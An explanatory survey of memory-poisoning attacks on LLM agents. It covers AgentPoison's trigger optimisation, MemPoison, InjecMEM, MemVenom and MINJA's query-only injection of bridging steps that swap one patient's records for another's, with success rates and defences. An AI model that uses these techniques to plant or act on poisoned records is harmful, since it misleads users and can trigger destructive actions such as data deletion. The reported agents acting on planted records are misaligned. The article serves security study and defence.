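# Memory poisoning of LLM agents: the main attack families and what each one targets

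## What is an AI agent's long-term memory, and what does it mean to poison it?

An AI agent is a large language model that plans a task and carries it out with tools such as web search, email or code execution. On its own, the model keeps nothing from one session to the next, because each session starts with a new context window, the text the model can read at one time. Developers therefore add long-term memory, a store that the agent writes to in one session and reads in later ones. In a memory poisoning attack, the attacker gets false or harmful content into that store, and the agent continues to act on it in sessions where the attacker has no part.

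*Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind a memory system of the same name, gives an example of ordinary memory use. A user mentions being vegetarian and avoiding dairy, then asks for dinner ideas in a later session. An agent without memory may well suggest chicken, but one with memory can retrieve a record (one stored entry, in any form) of the user's diet and suggest something they can eat. The agent could retrieve and use a false record in the same way.

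Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, write the cycle in two lines. While the agent handles an input U (the user's request plus any attached document or page), a writing function W adds records to the memory M:

M′ = M ∪ W(U, M)

When a new input U′ arrives in a later session, a retrieval function R selects some of the records, and the model G produces its answer y from the new input and those records together:

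y = G(U′, R(U′, M′))

So the answer depends on U, an input that the user may have forgotten weeks ago. Most real systems also tidy the store between the two steps. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, a survey by Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), calls this evolution, in which the system merges redundant records, resolves conflicts between records and drops those of little use.

### What the store holds

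*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) sorts long-term memory into three types. Factual memory holds statements about the user or the environment, such as preferences, company policies or a server's operating system. Experience memory holds past actions and their outcomes, so that the agent can repeat what worked. When the agent retrieves a past query with its solution, the pair serves as a demonstration, an example that the model imitates in answering the new query. Procedural memory holds skills, which are stored procedures that the agent follows when a task matches them.

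Dash and colleagues rate skills as the most damaging thing to corrupt, because a skill directs what the agent does, whereas a fact only informs its reasoning. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) describes a move towards storing skills as explicit, readable files that different agents and models can share.

The storage is often simple. Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, keeps two small text files, one of 2,200 characters for its own notes and one of 1,375 for a profile of the user. According to Nous Research's *Persistent Memory*, the software pastes both files whole into the system prompt, the standing instructions that open each session. Typical entries state that the user prefers concise responses, or that a project is a web service in a certain folder. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, works similarly. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* explains that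 each session loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of an index file, whichever comes first, and that Claude opens more detailed notes when it needs them. The *Memory overview* for OpenClaw, another agent, describes a file of lasting facts that loads at the start and dated daily notes that the agent can search.

### Who decides what to write

A user can decide what an agent stores in long-term memory by asking it to remember something, but more often a model decides. Dash and colleagues distinguish four routes into memory. The user may give an explicit instruction. A standing policy in the system prompt may tell the model to save whatever seems relevant. When a conversation fills the context window, the model may condense the history into a summary, which developers call compaction, and part of that summary goes into the store. Finally, an agent may turn a task it has just finished into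 a skill. Nous Research notes that Hermes may offer to do this after solving a complex problem.

The explicit instruction determines the wording of the record. On the other three routes, the model chooses what to store and how to phrase it, so an attacker can influence memory without giving a command. For example, the model can store a plausible statement from a web page because it looks useful.

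Some systems use a separate memory manager, rather than the conversing model, to decide what to store. In the 2025 design of Mem0, a language model read each new pair of messages, along with a running summary and the previous ten messages, and extracted candidate facts. It then compared each candidate with the ten most similar stored records and chose whether to add the fact, update an old record, delete one or do nothing. Mem0's *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026) describes a replacement that uses a single pass and only adds facts, so an old fact and its successor are both kept. Managers of this kind run in the background, which Pulipaka and colleagues consider a security weakness because the assistant has already taken in whatever the attacker supplied by the time the manager starts, and a defence that watches the live conversation acts too early to stop the write.

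Whichever component writes to memory tends to receive the user's words, fetched pages and tool results as one run of text. Dash and colleagues argue that models cannot reliably tell these sources apart, and that most systems don't store a record's provenance, meaning where it came from. A sentence from a stranger's web page can therefore later look like something the user said.

### How the agent finds a record again

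An agent can load its whole memory into every session if the memory is only a dozen lines long. A larger memory requires retrieval, which selects records and places them in the model's context for a new task. The usual method is similarity search. A small auxiliary model converts each record into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The system converts the new query too, compares it with each record, and returns the few closest matches. The common measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two lists when they are treated as arrows. It is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

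Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show the idea. In this example, they roughly represent food, travel and bookings, and office work. If the user asks for a place to have dinner with a client near the hotel, the query might have the embedding (0.8, 0.6, 0). Five invented memory records would then score as follows.

| Record | Embedding | Similarity to the query |
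|---|---|---|
| Client dinners are usually at a Thai restaurant | (0.96, 0.28, 0) | 0.94 |
| The user is vegetarian and avoids dairy | (1, 0, 0) | 0.80 |
| The user likes hotels near the client's office | (0, 1, 0) | 0.60 |
| Travel expense claims are due on Fridays | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.36 |
| The weekly status report goes to the whole team | (0, 0, 1) | 0.00 |

All these arrows have length 1, so the similarity is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. For the Thai restaurant, it is 0.8 × 0.96 + 0.6 × 0.28, or about 0.94. If the system returns three records, the model receives the ones about the restaurant, the diet and the hotel preference, but not the one about expense claims.

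A poisoned record is one whose content an attacker chose or induced. Suppose one is added to the store, recording that the user books client dinners through a certain website, and its embedding is (0.6, 0.8, 0). It scores 0.96, ranks first and pushes out the hotel preference. If the store already held three better matches, the poisoned record would not be retrieved and would have no effect. Several published attacks therefore use text worded so that its embedding is close to those of the expected queries.

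Some systems no longer rely on similarity search alone. OpenClaw combines it with keyword matching, and Mem0 adds a third score for names of people, places and things.

### Writing, retrieval and use

Memory poisoning succeeds only if the poisoned record enters the store, a later query retrieves it, and the model acts on it as the attacker intended. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (Zang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of all three stages. A documentation page falsely names the attacker's server as the official download mirror for a software package. An agent reads the page and saves the address as an installation note. When someone asks it to deploy the package in a later session, the agent retrieves the note and recommends the malicious mirror.

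The attack can fail at any stage. The memory writer may leave out the line about the mirror when it condenses the page, so there is nothing to retrieve. The note may survive but rank below other notes on the same package, so the model never sees it. Or the model may see the note but ignore it after finding the real address in the package's own files. This last safeguard is less reliable than it sounds. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which a sufficiently prominent retrieved record overrode the user's explicit instruction and determined which tools the agent called, in what order and with what arguments.

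Each stage has its own success rate. The write rate is the share of attempts in which the poisoned record enters memory, the retrieval rate is the share of later queries that bring it back, and the use rate is the share of those retrievals in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. The end-to-end success rate is the product of the three, provided that each rate covers only cases that passed the previous stage. For example, rates of 90%, 50% and 60% give an end-to-end success rate of 27%.

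Results from Dash and colleagues show that measuring only one stage of an attack can mislead. They tested poisoned content on OpenClaw, running the model GPT-OSS-120B, and measured writing to memory separately from later influence on behaviour, which combines retrieval and use. Content that openly ordered the agent to save something got into memory in 18.25% of cases, and 44.23% of those records affected a later session. Content that made the order conditional on a reply the user was likely to give anyway got in 67.89% of the time, but only 13.79% of those records affected a later session. The conditional version was written to memory nearly four times as often, but multiplying the two stages gives it an overall success rate of about 9%, compared with about 8% for the open order.

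The stages also interfere with each other, because the attacker has to satisfy all of them with one piece of text. When Zang and colleagues ran four existing attacks against four memory systems, rewording the planted text to make it easier to retrieve cut the average write rate from 59.4% to 47.3%. Later queries retrieved the text 93.1% of the time when the researchers placed it directly in the store, but only 77.9% of the time when the memory writer processed it first, because summarising strips out some of the cues that the search depends on.

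### Prompt injection, poisoned documents and trained backdoors

Memory poisoning overlaps with an older attack, indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in content that the agent reads, such as a web page or an email. The usual injection works only while the hidden text is in the context window. Dash and colleagues note that an injection therefore has to be present every time, whereas memory poisoning needs one successful write. David Kasabji of the security firm Conscia, interviewed in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026), describes a planted falsehood that an assistant recalls weeks later in a conversation unconnected with the attacker. The two attacks often occur together because an injection is one way to cause the write, and the result is memory poisoning if its effect outlasts the session. A filter that examines one session at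 a time may not see both the attacker's text and the harm, because the harm can appear in a later session that no longer contains the text.

Memory poisoning more closely resembles the poisoning of a reference collection. Many systems answer questions from a fixed body of documents, such as product manuals, using much the same similarity search as agent memory. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. An attacker who slips a false document into the collection can steer the answers. But the collection changes only when someone adds to it, while an agent's memory changes as a by-product of the agent's own work. Hu and colleagues likewise distinguish static access to knowledge from a persistent state that keeps evolving. Because an agent's memory keeps changing, planted content must survive the agent's rewriting, and one bad record can produce others. Lin and colleagues report a study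 in which an agent repeatedly distilled new skills from its own work. Removing the harmful original skills recovered little of the lost performance. Also removing everything descended from them recovered more, but not all of it. The distinction between the two kinds of store isn't sharp, since some attacks work on both.

Memory poisoning differs from a trained backdoor, in which the attacker tampers with the model's training so that a particular input triggers hidden behaviour. A trained backdoor is stored in the model's weights, the numbers set by training, so everyone who runs that model gets it. Memory poisoning does not change the weights, and the same model behaves normally with a clean memory store. Some papers on memory attacks also use the terms "backdoor" or "sleeper", but they mean a record that lies unused until the right query arrives.

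### Three questions and four families

Published attacks on memory differ in what the attacker plants, what access the attack requires, and what counts as success. The attacker may plant a worked example, a fact, or an account of a past task. Direct write permission to the store is the hardest access to get. An ordinary account on an agent with shared memory (one store that serves many users) is much easier, and control of a web page that the agent might visit is easier still. The "attack success rate" of Dash and colleagues measures only writing to memory, while the "attack utilization rate" of Zang and colleagues requires a change in the agent's behaviour after all three stages. The most striking figure in *Hidden in Memory*, 99.8% on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, is a write rate.

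Trigger attacks, the best known of which is AgentPoison, plant examples in the memory store that the agent retrieves when a later query contains a chosen phrase. Query-only attacks such as MINJA don't need write permission, because the attacker asks the agent questions that lead it to write the harmful records itself. Attacks through outside content, including the one that Pulipaka and colleagues built, plant a false fact through a document, web page or email that the agent reads for someone else. Fabricated-success attacks such as MemoryGraft give the agent records of tasks that supposedly went well, and the agent copies the procedure when a similar task comes up, without needing a trigger phrase.

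## How can a trigger phrase make an agent retrieve planted examples?

The records planted in a trigger attack have no effect until a query contains the attacker's chosen phrase, the trigger. *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) was the first to use this method against agents that retrieve from a long-term memory or knowledge base. It builds on backdoor attacks on in-context learning, in which the attacker puts examples containing an odd phrase directly into a model's prompt and the model learns to associate the phrase with a bad answer. An agent instead selects its examples from thousands of records by similarity search, so the attacker must also make the search return the planted ones.

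### What the attacker plants

Chen and colleagues treat memory as a collection of query-solution pairs, and the agent uses the pairs whose queries are closest to the new one as demonstrations. To make a planted pair, the attacker takes an ordinary query, inserts the trigger, and attaches a solution that ends in the action they want. For example, a driving agent might stop suddenly, or an agent that handles health records might delete a patient's data.

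The planted solution can be correct. For their driving agent, Chen and colleagues took genuine records in which the car had good reason to stop and only added the trigger to the query. An auditor would find the decision in such a record sensible, but the model receives several demonstrations in which the trigger and a stop occur together, and it may then stop on an open road when the trigger appears. For their other two agents, the researchers rewrote the solutions, which works but is easier to spot.

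### Why a distant, tight cluster wins the search

The attacker chooses the words of the trigger by optimisation, with an objective in four parts. Two of them concern retrieval. Write E for the embedder, t for the trigger, and q ⊕ t for a query q with the trigger inserted. Q is a set of sample queries, and c₁ to c_N are the centres of the N clusters that the ordinary stored queries form. The uniqueness loss is

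L_uni(t) = −(1 / (N·|Q|)) · Σₙ Σⱼ ‖E(qⱼ ⊕ t) − cₙ‖

Apart from the minus sign, this is the average distance between the triggered queries and the ordinary clusters, so a lower loss means that the triggered queries lie further away. The compactness loss is

L_cpt(t) = (1 / |Q|) · Σⱼ ‖E(qⱼ ⊕ t) − Ē(t)‖

where Ē(t) is the mean embedding of all the triggered queries. This is their average distance from their own centre, so a lower loss means a tighter group. The search minimises L_uni + λ·L_cpt, with λ as a weight between the two.

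The remaining two parts are constraints. The target-action part requires the model to produce the attacker's chosen action with sufficient probability when given a triggered query and the retrieved demonstrations. The coherence part requires the triggered query to be reasonably predictable under GPT-2, a small language model, which rules out gibberish.

A two-dimensional toy embedding shows why the first two parts matter. Cosine similarity depends only on direction, so a single angle can represent each text. Suppose a driving agent has four ordinary records, the attacker adds two, and the agent retrieves the two closest matches. An ordinary query is at 35°, and adding the trigger moves it to 172°.

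| Record | Direction | Similarity to the ordinary query | Similarity to the triggered query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down for a cyclist | 0° | 0.82 | −0.99 |
| Keep distance from the car ahead | 25° | 0.98 | −0.84 |
| Move over for a parked van | 50° | 0.97 | −0.53 |
| Give way at a junction | 75° | 0.77 | −0.12 |
| Planted record A | 165° | −0.64 | 0.99 |
| Planted record B | 180° | −0.82 | 0.99 |

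Without the trigger, the agent retrieves the records about the car ahead and the parked van, and the planted records rank last. With the trigger, it retrieves only the two planted records. Adding a thousand more ordinary records between 0° and 75° would not change this, because none of them would be any closer to 172°. A few planted records can therefore outrank many thousands of ordinary ones.

If the trigger put queries in a tight group close to the ordinary queries, with the planted records at 35° and 50°, the ordinary query at 35° would retrieve a planted record first. The agent would then misbehave for users who had never seen the trigger. The uniqueness loss differs between the close and distant groups. With each ordinary record as its own cluster centre, it is −1.79 for triggered queries at 165°, 172° and 180°, and −0.43 for those at 35°, 42° and 50°. The compactness loss is 0.09 for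 both groups.

Planted records that are far from the ordinary ones but also far from each other fail in another way. If the planted records sat at 120° and 240° and a triggered query landed at 110°, the agent would retrieve the planted record at 120° and the ordinary one at 75°, so the model would see one example of each kind.

To search for such a trigger, a language model first suggests a few phrases that suit the agent's task. The algorithm then picks a random token (a word or piece of a word) in a phrase and shortlists 500 replacements using gradients, which estimate how each substitution would change the loss. It samples 100 of these, favouring readable ones, and drops any that violate the target-action limit without improving on the previous round. The best phrases go into the next round. Computing the gradients requires access to the embedder's internals. The attacker doesn't need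 the same access to the agent's language model, because running it repeatedly and counting the target actions gives a usable estimate of how likely they are.

The uniqueness and compactness terms both contribute a lot to retrieval. In tests on a GPT-3.5 question-answering agent, Chen and colleagues measured a retrieval rate of 65.5% with the full objective, 38.6% without the compactness term and 25.5% without the uniqueness term.

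### Results on three agents

Chen and colleagues attacked three existing agents. Agent-Driver plans a car's movements using 23,000 recorded driving experiences. They planted 20 records in its memory and used a 6-token trigger. The second agent answers questions using 10,000 Wikipedia passages and is built on ReAct, a method in which the model alternates between reasoning and actions. Here they planted 4 records and used a 5-token trigger. EHRAgent writes database code to answer questions about health records. It originally had four stored experiences, but nearly every attack worked against so small a memory, so they enlarged it to 700. For this agent they planted 2 records and used a 2-token trigger.

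The three agents each ran on GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 with two kinds of embedder, for 12 set-ups in total. The rows below show each agent's average over its four set-ups, and the last row shows the paper's overall averages.

| Agent | Retrieval | Target action | End-to-end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 81.2% | 80.3% | 57.5% |
| Question answering | 63.8% | 43.1% | 68.5% |
| Health records | 98.4% | 54.7% | 61.6% |
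| All | 81.2% | 59.4% | 62.6% |

The paper's abstract reports an average attack success rate above 80% on each agent. Only the retrieval success rate averages above 80% across the agents, and it is well below that on the question-answering agent. The abstract also gives a poisoning rate under 0.1%. That is correct for the driving and question-answering agents, but the remaining agent has 2 poisoned records in 700, or about 0.3%.

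The end-to-end rate is not simply the product of the other two columns. Retrieval counts as successful only if every record the agent retrieves is planted, which is stricter than requiring at least one. The target-action rate covers only the cases with successful retrieval. The end-to-end rate covers all triggered queries and measures the effect on the outside world, such as a car that strays too far from its correct path over the next three seconds, a wrong or useless answer, or a command that deletes the database. Multiplying the first two averages gives 48%, well below the measured end-to-end average of 62.6%.

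The mismatch is widest in one Llama 3 set-up of the health agent, which produced the target action in 7.7% of successful retrievals and the harmful outcome in 68.9% of all queries. So an agent can cause the harmful outcome without taking the exact action the attacker planned.

In question answering, an attack's end-to-end success rate can be high even when the attack fails, because the agent also gives wrong answers on its own. In one Llama 3 set-up, a rival method called BadChain made the agent retrieve planted examples for only 1.2% of queries and never produced the target action, but its end-to-end success rate was still 45.1%. That agent answered about half the questions wrong when nobody was attacking it. AgentPoison's 72.5% in the same set-up should therefore be compared with about 45%, not zero.

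Chen and colleagues report that the attack lowered normal accuracy by 0.74 percentage points on average. Their results give that figure only if set-ups where accuracy rose are counted as zero change. With the gains included, the average loss is 0.03 points. The largest drop was from 51.0% to 47.0%, on the question-answering agent. By either average, the attack is hard to notice from the agent's ordinary performance, as expected from the toy example.

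*BackdoorAgent* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reran AgentPoison on five models newer than GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini. The attack's success rate ranged from 76% to 98% on a coding agent, from 39% to 95% on a driving agent and from 28% to 57% on question answering. The rate was lowest for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on driving and question answering, but it was 87% for that model on the coding agent, where the attack's goal was a destructive operation such as deleting a database. The experiment swapped a compromised memory component into each agent, so it did not test whether an attacker could write the poisoned examples into memory.

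### Other embedders, single records and altered wording

An attacker often won't know which embedder an agent uses. Chen and colleagues therefore optimised triggers on one embedder and tested them on agents that used another. The triggers generally kept working across five open embedders, best between those with similar training, and they also worked on OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, which outsiders can access only through an API. Their explanation is that a region ordinary queries leave empty in one embedder is probably empty in others trained on similar data. If so, the attacker can prepare a trigger on a free public embedder.

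The paper also highlights success with a single planted record and a one-token trigger, but these were two separate experiments. Average retrieval was 62.0% with one planted record and a four-token trigger, and 79.0% with 32 planted records and a one-token trigger. The paper's definition of retrieval requires every retrieved record to be a planted one, so the 62.0% can meet it only if the agent retrieved one record at a time.

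A trigger can still retrieve the planted examples after small changes, though less often. On the driving agent, the retrieval rate was 80.0% with the exact trigger, 78.4% with an extra word inserted and 66.0% after a rewording that kept the meaning. Three random letters cut it to 46.9%, probably because stray letters can change several tokens at once.

Chen and colleagues also tested two defences. A perplexity filter blocks queries that are too improbable according to a language model. Query rephrasing has another model rewrite the whole query before retrieval. On the driving agent, the attack's end-to-end success rate was 47.2% with the filter and 50.0% with rephrasing, against 56.8% for the undefended GPT-3.5 agent. Neither defence helped on question answering, where the rates were 61.2% and 62.0%, against 58.6% without a defence.

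Results differ for the health agent, which the main comparison leaves out but the appendix covers. Rephrasing reduced its retrieval rate from 98.9% to 34.0% and end-to-end attack success from 58.3% to 17.0%. The health trigger had only two tokens and no obvious connection to the queries, so a rewriting model could easily drop or replace it. Rephrasing seems to be a decent defence against some triggers but useless against others.

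### Who writes to the store, and who supplies the trigger?

All these experiments assume that the planted records are already in the store and the trigger is already in the query. Chen and colleagues justify the first assumption by pointing to agents whose memory is hosted by an outside retrieval service or draws on an unverified knowledge base, and note that anyone can edit Wikipedia. The assumption is plausible for an agent that answers questions from Wikipedia passages, but much less plausible for a driving agent's log of its own experience. An attacker would need to be an insider or to have broken in to write to that log, and someone with that much access may have simpler ways to cause harm.

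Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, object that attackers usually have no privileged access to the store or to other users' queries. Their attack, MINJA, requires neither kind of access. *MEMSAD* (2026), a paper on detecting poisoned records, also ranks AgentPoison as requiring more access than MINJA.

The second assumption gets less attention but may be harder to satisfy. Chen and colleagues insert the trigger into the test queries. An attacker who types the trigger mostly harms their own session, unless the action affects other people, as deleting health records would. For a victim to type it, the trigger has to be a phrase they would use anyway, and optimised triggers tend to be odd combinations of words. The success rates above therefore apply only to queries that contain the trigger, and they don't measure how often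 an innocent query would contain it.

Two later designs don't need the user to type the trigger. *MemVenom* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) attacks web agents that navigate by screenshots, using a small image on the page as the trigger. It optimises the image much as Chen and colleagues optimise a phrase, so that screenshots containing it form a tight group far from the rest. The user only has to send the agent to a page with the image, and the attack's success rate reached 99.15% on web agents running on GPT-5-family models. The attacker still has to insert the records directly.

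*InjecMEM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the trigger phrase with a topic. The attacker sends the agent one message full of cues for a broad subject such as health, and the agent logs it. Later questions on that subject may then retrieve the message. The attacker needs no access to the memory store, and the questions need no special phrase. But the planted record has to compete with every genuine record on the topic, whereas AgentPoison made retrieval reliable by using a trigger that led to an otherwise empty region of the embedding space. *InjecMEM* reports retrieval rates of at most 35.4%, and success rates of at most 76.6% once the agent has retrieved the record. Even if both maxima came from the same test, the combined rate would be about 27%. The attacker also needs the weights of the agent's language model, or of a closely related one, to optimise the part of the message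 that steers the answer.

### When the memory system rewrites what it stores

AgentPoison also depends on the store keeping each planted record word for word. Systems such as Mem0 extract and rephrase facts instead. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, designed a trigger attack for such systems. (A separate benchmark has the same name, *MemPoison* (2026).)

Wang and colleagues' attacker needs no direct access to the memory store. The poisoned text can arrive through an ordinary chat message to an agent with shared memory, such as an assistant that serves a whole workplace channel, or through a web page, document or email that the victim's own agent reads. They suggest hiding the trigger in a page that the user later asks the agent to summarise, or choosing a phrase that suits the victim's habits. The attacker also needs an embedder to optimise against, but a local copy of a public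 one is enough.

In the first activation route, an attacker who controls a page that the agent is reading hides the trigger there. The attacker could instead put the malicious instruction straight into the page, as in ordinary indirect prompt injection, but a filter can recognise an instruction more easily than a trigger that looks like a name. Wang and colleagues tested queries that already contained the trigger, so their main figures do not measure whether a trigger hidden in a page would reach the query, which this route depends on.

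Simply joining a trigger to a malicious statement fails in these systems because the extraction model may drop the trigger as noise. It may store the two parts as separate facts, so that a query with the trigger retrieves a record with no harmful content. Or it may paraphrase the trigger, so that a later query with the original trigger no longer matches it.

Wang and colleagues deal with the first two by having GPT-4 write a sentence in which the trigger and the malicious content depend on each other, so that neither makes sense as a separate fact. To make the trigger survive paraphrasing, they optimise it to look like the name of a person, place or organisation, since rewriting models tend to copy names exactly. A separate model that recognises names in text scores how much each candidate trigger looks like a name.

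The last component is close to AgentPoison's first two losses. One term pulls texts with the trigger towards their common centre, and another keeps them away from ordinary records. For each ordinary cluster, the second term adds a penalty of max(0, δ − d), where d is the trigger's distance from the cluster and δ is a chosen margin. Unlike the uniqueness loss, this penalty falls to zero once the trigger is far enough away, so the rest of the search can focus on tightening the group of triggered texts.

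To test the attack, Wang and colleagues gave personal, medical and financial agents 2,000 ordinary records each and tried to plant one poisoned record through a single message. They compared a store that keeps text verbatim with three systems that extract and rewrite it, and they adapted AgentPoison to work through conversation. The table gives end-to-end success for the personal, medical and financial agents, in that order.

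| Memory system | AgentPoison, adapted | MemPoison |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim store | 72%, 51%, 43% | 99%, 94%, 92% |
| A-Mem | 31%, 8%, 6% | 89%, 90%, 90% |
| LangMem | 2%, 0%, 0% | 83%, 77%, 79% |
| Mem0 | 2%, 0%, 0% | 95%, 94%, 91% |

AgentPoison fails almost completely in the lower rows because Chen and colleagues designed it for a different setting, in which the attacker has direct write access. The comparison is still useful for understanding the rewriting step. On Mem0, the trigger and the malicious content of the adapted AgentPoison both reached the personal agent's memory in 57% of attempts, but triggered queries returned the poisoned record as the top match only 3% of the time. When Wang and colleagues removed the linking sentence from their own attack, both parts also entered memory about half the time, but retrieval was zero.

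Three-token triggers worked best. A single token was too weak to dominate retrieval, and the rewriting model more often paraphrased or shortened triggers of four or five tokens.

Attention weights help explain how three tokens can move the embedding of a whole sentence. These weights determine how much each word draws on the others as the embedder builds the embedding. Wang and colleagues examined them in an embedder called MiniLM. When the trigger came before a question about a red light, attention moved from the words "red" and "light" to the trigger. Queries on quite different topics therefore end up close together once they share the trigger.

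A trigger built for one embedder generally worked better against other embedders whose embeddings crowd into a narrow cone, so that even randomly paired texts get high similarity scores. The researchers did not test systems that combine embeddings with keyword matching, but they expect the triggers to transfer less well there.

Perplexity filters and paraphrasing were less effective against MemPoison than against AgentPoison. A strict perplexity filter on candidate records cut MemPoison's success rate to 40%, but it also discarded useful memories, and normal accuracy was 71%, compared with 86% under the loosest filter. When another model paraphrased both the records and the queries, MemPoison's success rate stayed between 77% and 89%, while AgentPoison's was zero.

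The model that writes the memory mattered more than either defence. When a separate memory system did the writing, the end-to-end success rate was between 82% and 95% on seven models, including 88% on Claude Opus 4.6. Wang and colleagues then attacked Hermes, the Nous Research agent, in which the conversing model itself decides what to store. They used the normal chat interface to present a harmful medical recommendation as the user's preference. The success rate was 100% on three models, including DeepSeek-R1, and 71% on GPT-5.4, but only 12% on Claude Opus 4.6.

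Claude stored the record in 20% of attempts and, once it was in memory, followed it in about 60% of cases, so most of the protection came from refusing to store it. Wang and colleagues conclude that safety training may work better when a model decides what to remember than when it answers from memories it already has.

The Hermes test is weaker evidence about triggers. Hermes pastes its two memory files whole into every session, so if the record went into one of them, it would have been in the model's context with or without the trigger. Wang and colleagues report no retrieval rate for Hermes and no results for queries without the trigger.

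## How can a user plant records in shared memory by sending ordinary queries?

In Dong and colleagues' MINJA attack, the attacker is an ordinary user who only sends queries and reads the answers. The agent saves these exchanges as it does any other user's. If users share one memory, the agent can later use a record from the attacker's session as a demonstration when answering someone else's query.

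In MINJA, the attacker chooses a victim term, such as one patient's ID, and a target term, such as another patient's ID, then tries to make the agent answer any question about the victim term as if it were about the target. The attack doesn't need an odd trigger phrase, because people who ask about the first patient will type that ID anyway.

### How a question about patient A returns patient B's data

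EHRAgent, the health-record agent from the AgentPoison tests, saves each question with the agent's reasoning and database code, and reuses these records as demonstrations. An attacker might want questions about patient A to return patient B's data, so that a doctor who asks what A is taking sees B's prescriptions. To do this, the attacker needs records in which someone asks about A and the agent looks up B.

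On its own, such a record makes little sense because nothing connects the question to the lookup. Dong and colleagues add bridging steps, statements at the start of the agent's reasoning that link A to B. For example, a bridging step can claim that the database now keeps A's data under B's ID. This claim fits any question about A, whether it concerns weight or prescriptions. It comes first so that a model imitating the record will state the link before deciding whose data to look up.

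The attacker can't write the bridging steps into memory directly, so the agent has to generate them. The attacker asks a genuine question about A and appends an indication prompt, a short note containing the false claim and an instruction directing the agent to B. The agent repeats the claim in its reasoning, runs code for B and saves the exchange.

The saved question still includes the note, which a doctor's question would not. Since the agent finds records by comparing questions, the extra text makes the poisoned record harder to retrieve. Dong and colleagues solve this with progressive shortening, in which the attacker repeats the question and cuts a little more of the note each time. For patient IDs, this takes five rounds.

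| Round | The attacker sends | Likely closest record | The agent saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Question about A with the whole note | A genuine question | Question and note, link from A to B, code for B |
| 2 to 4 | The same question with less of the note | The previous round's record | Question and shorter note, same link, code for B |
| 5 | The question alone | Round 4's record | Plain question, same link, code for B |

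The finished record is (a, [b, R]), where a is an ordinary question containing the victim term, b is the bridging steps and R is the reasoning that would correctly answer the same question about the target. Dong and colleagues show one such record, in which the question asks for one patient's first measured weight but the code filters the admissions table by another patient's ID. The question looks harmless, so a reader would notice the swap only in the reasoning or the code.

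Shortening seems to matter less than this account suggests. On three pairs of drugs, skipping it reduced the injection rate from 93.3% to 75.6%, but the attack's success on later questions fell only from 87.8% to 82.2%. Some of the drug names were long and distinctive, which may have been enough for the agent to retrieve a record with the note still attached.

### Results on three agents

Dong and colleagues tested three agents on four datasets. EHRAgent answered questions about two hospital databases, MIMIC-III and eICU. The attack made it swap one patient for another when answering from MIMIC-III, and one drug for another when answering from eICU. The shopping agent RAP worked in Webshop, a simulated store with 1.18 million real products, and the attack steered it to a different item. The researchers built the third agent to answer multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark covering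 57 subjects. The attack made this agent move its answer four letters along the alphabet whenever a certain word appeared in the question.

EHRAgent ran on GPT-4, and the other two agents ran on both GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Each of the six configurations tested had nine victim-target pairs. For each pair, the attacker started from 15 questions containing the victim term (10 for MMLU). Including every round of shortening, the attacker sent between 60 and 90 messages per pair. The researchers mixed these with 50 ordinary queries from other users (30 for MMLU), then tested the agent on 30 new questions containing the victim term (10 for MMLU).

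The injection success rate is the share of attack queries for which the agent produced the attacker's reasoning, which is roughly the write rate. The attack success rate is the share of the new questions for which it did so. This second rate covers both retrieval and use of the planted records. It already reflects failed injections, so multiplying the two rates would count those failures twice.

| Agent and model | Dataset | Injection | Attack success | Lowest and highest pair |
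|---|---|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent, GPT-4 | MIMIC-III | 95.6% | 57.0% | 43.3%, 76.7% |
| EHRAgent, GPT-4 | eICU | 98.5% | 90.0% | 86.7%, 96.7% |
| RAP, GPT-4 | Webshop | 96.3% | 77.4% | 56.7%, 96.7% |
| RAP, GPT-4o | Webshop | 99.3% | 98.9% | 93.3%, 100% |
| Question answering, GPT-4 | MMLU | 100% | 68.9% | 40%, 100% |
| Question answering, GPT-4o | MMLU | 100% | 68.9% | 30%, 100% |

Injection success averages 98.2%, and attack success averages 76.8%. Injection is easier because the attacker writes the query. By the second round, the memory holds an almost identical question that the agent has just answered as the attacker wants, so the agent only has to repeat itself. A victim's question may share nothing with the poisoned records except the victim term, so the agent may retrieve fewer of those records, and it has to apply the link from A to B to a new question.

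The attack lowered average performance on unrelated queries by less than 2 points for the health and shopping agents, but by 10 points on MMLU. Dong and colleagues attribute the larger drop to poisoned records taking the place of useful examples. Even for questions without the victim term, only about 3.2 of the five demonstrations were genuine. Retrieving eight demonstrations reduced the loss to 4.4 points.

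### What happens when the store also holds genuine records?

In these experiments, none of the ordinary users asked about the victim term, so the attacker's records were the only ones about patient A. A MIMIC-III attack could also leave more poisoned records than genuine ones in the store, up to 75 compared with 54.

Dong and colleagues varied the number of ordinary queries from 25 to 100, using three pairs per dataset. Attack success fell from 68.9% to 31.1% on MIMIC-III but changed little on eICU (95.6% to 88.9%) and the shopping agent (98.9% to 97.8%). They attribute the drop to MIMIC-III's questions, which are short and similar in structure for every patient. Questions about two patients' weights have nearly the same text, so genuine records about other patients can displace the poisoned ones.

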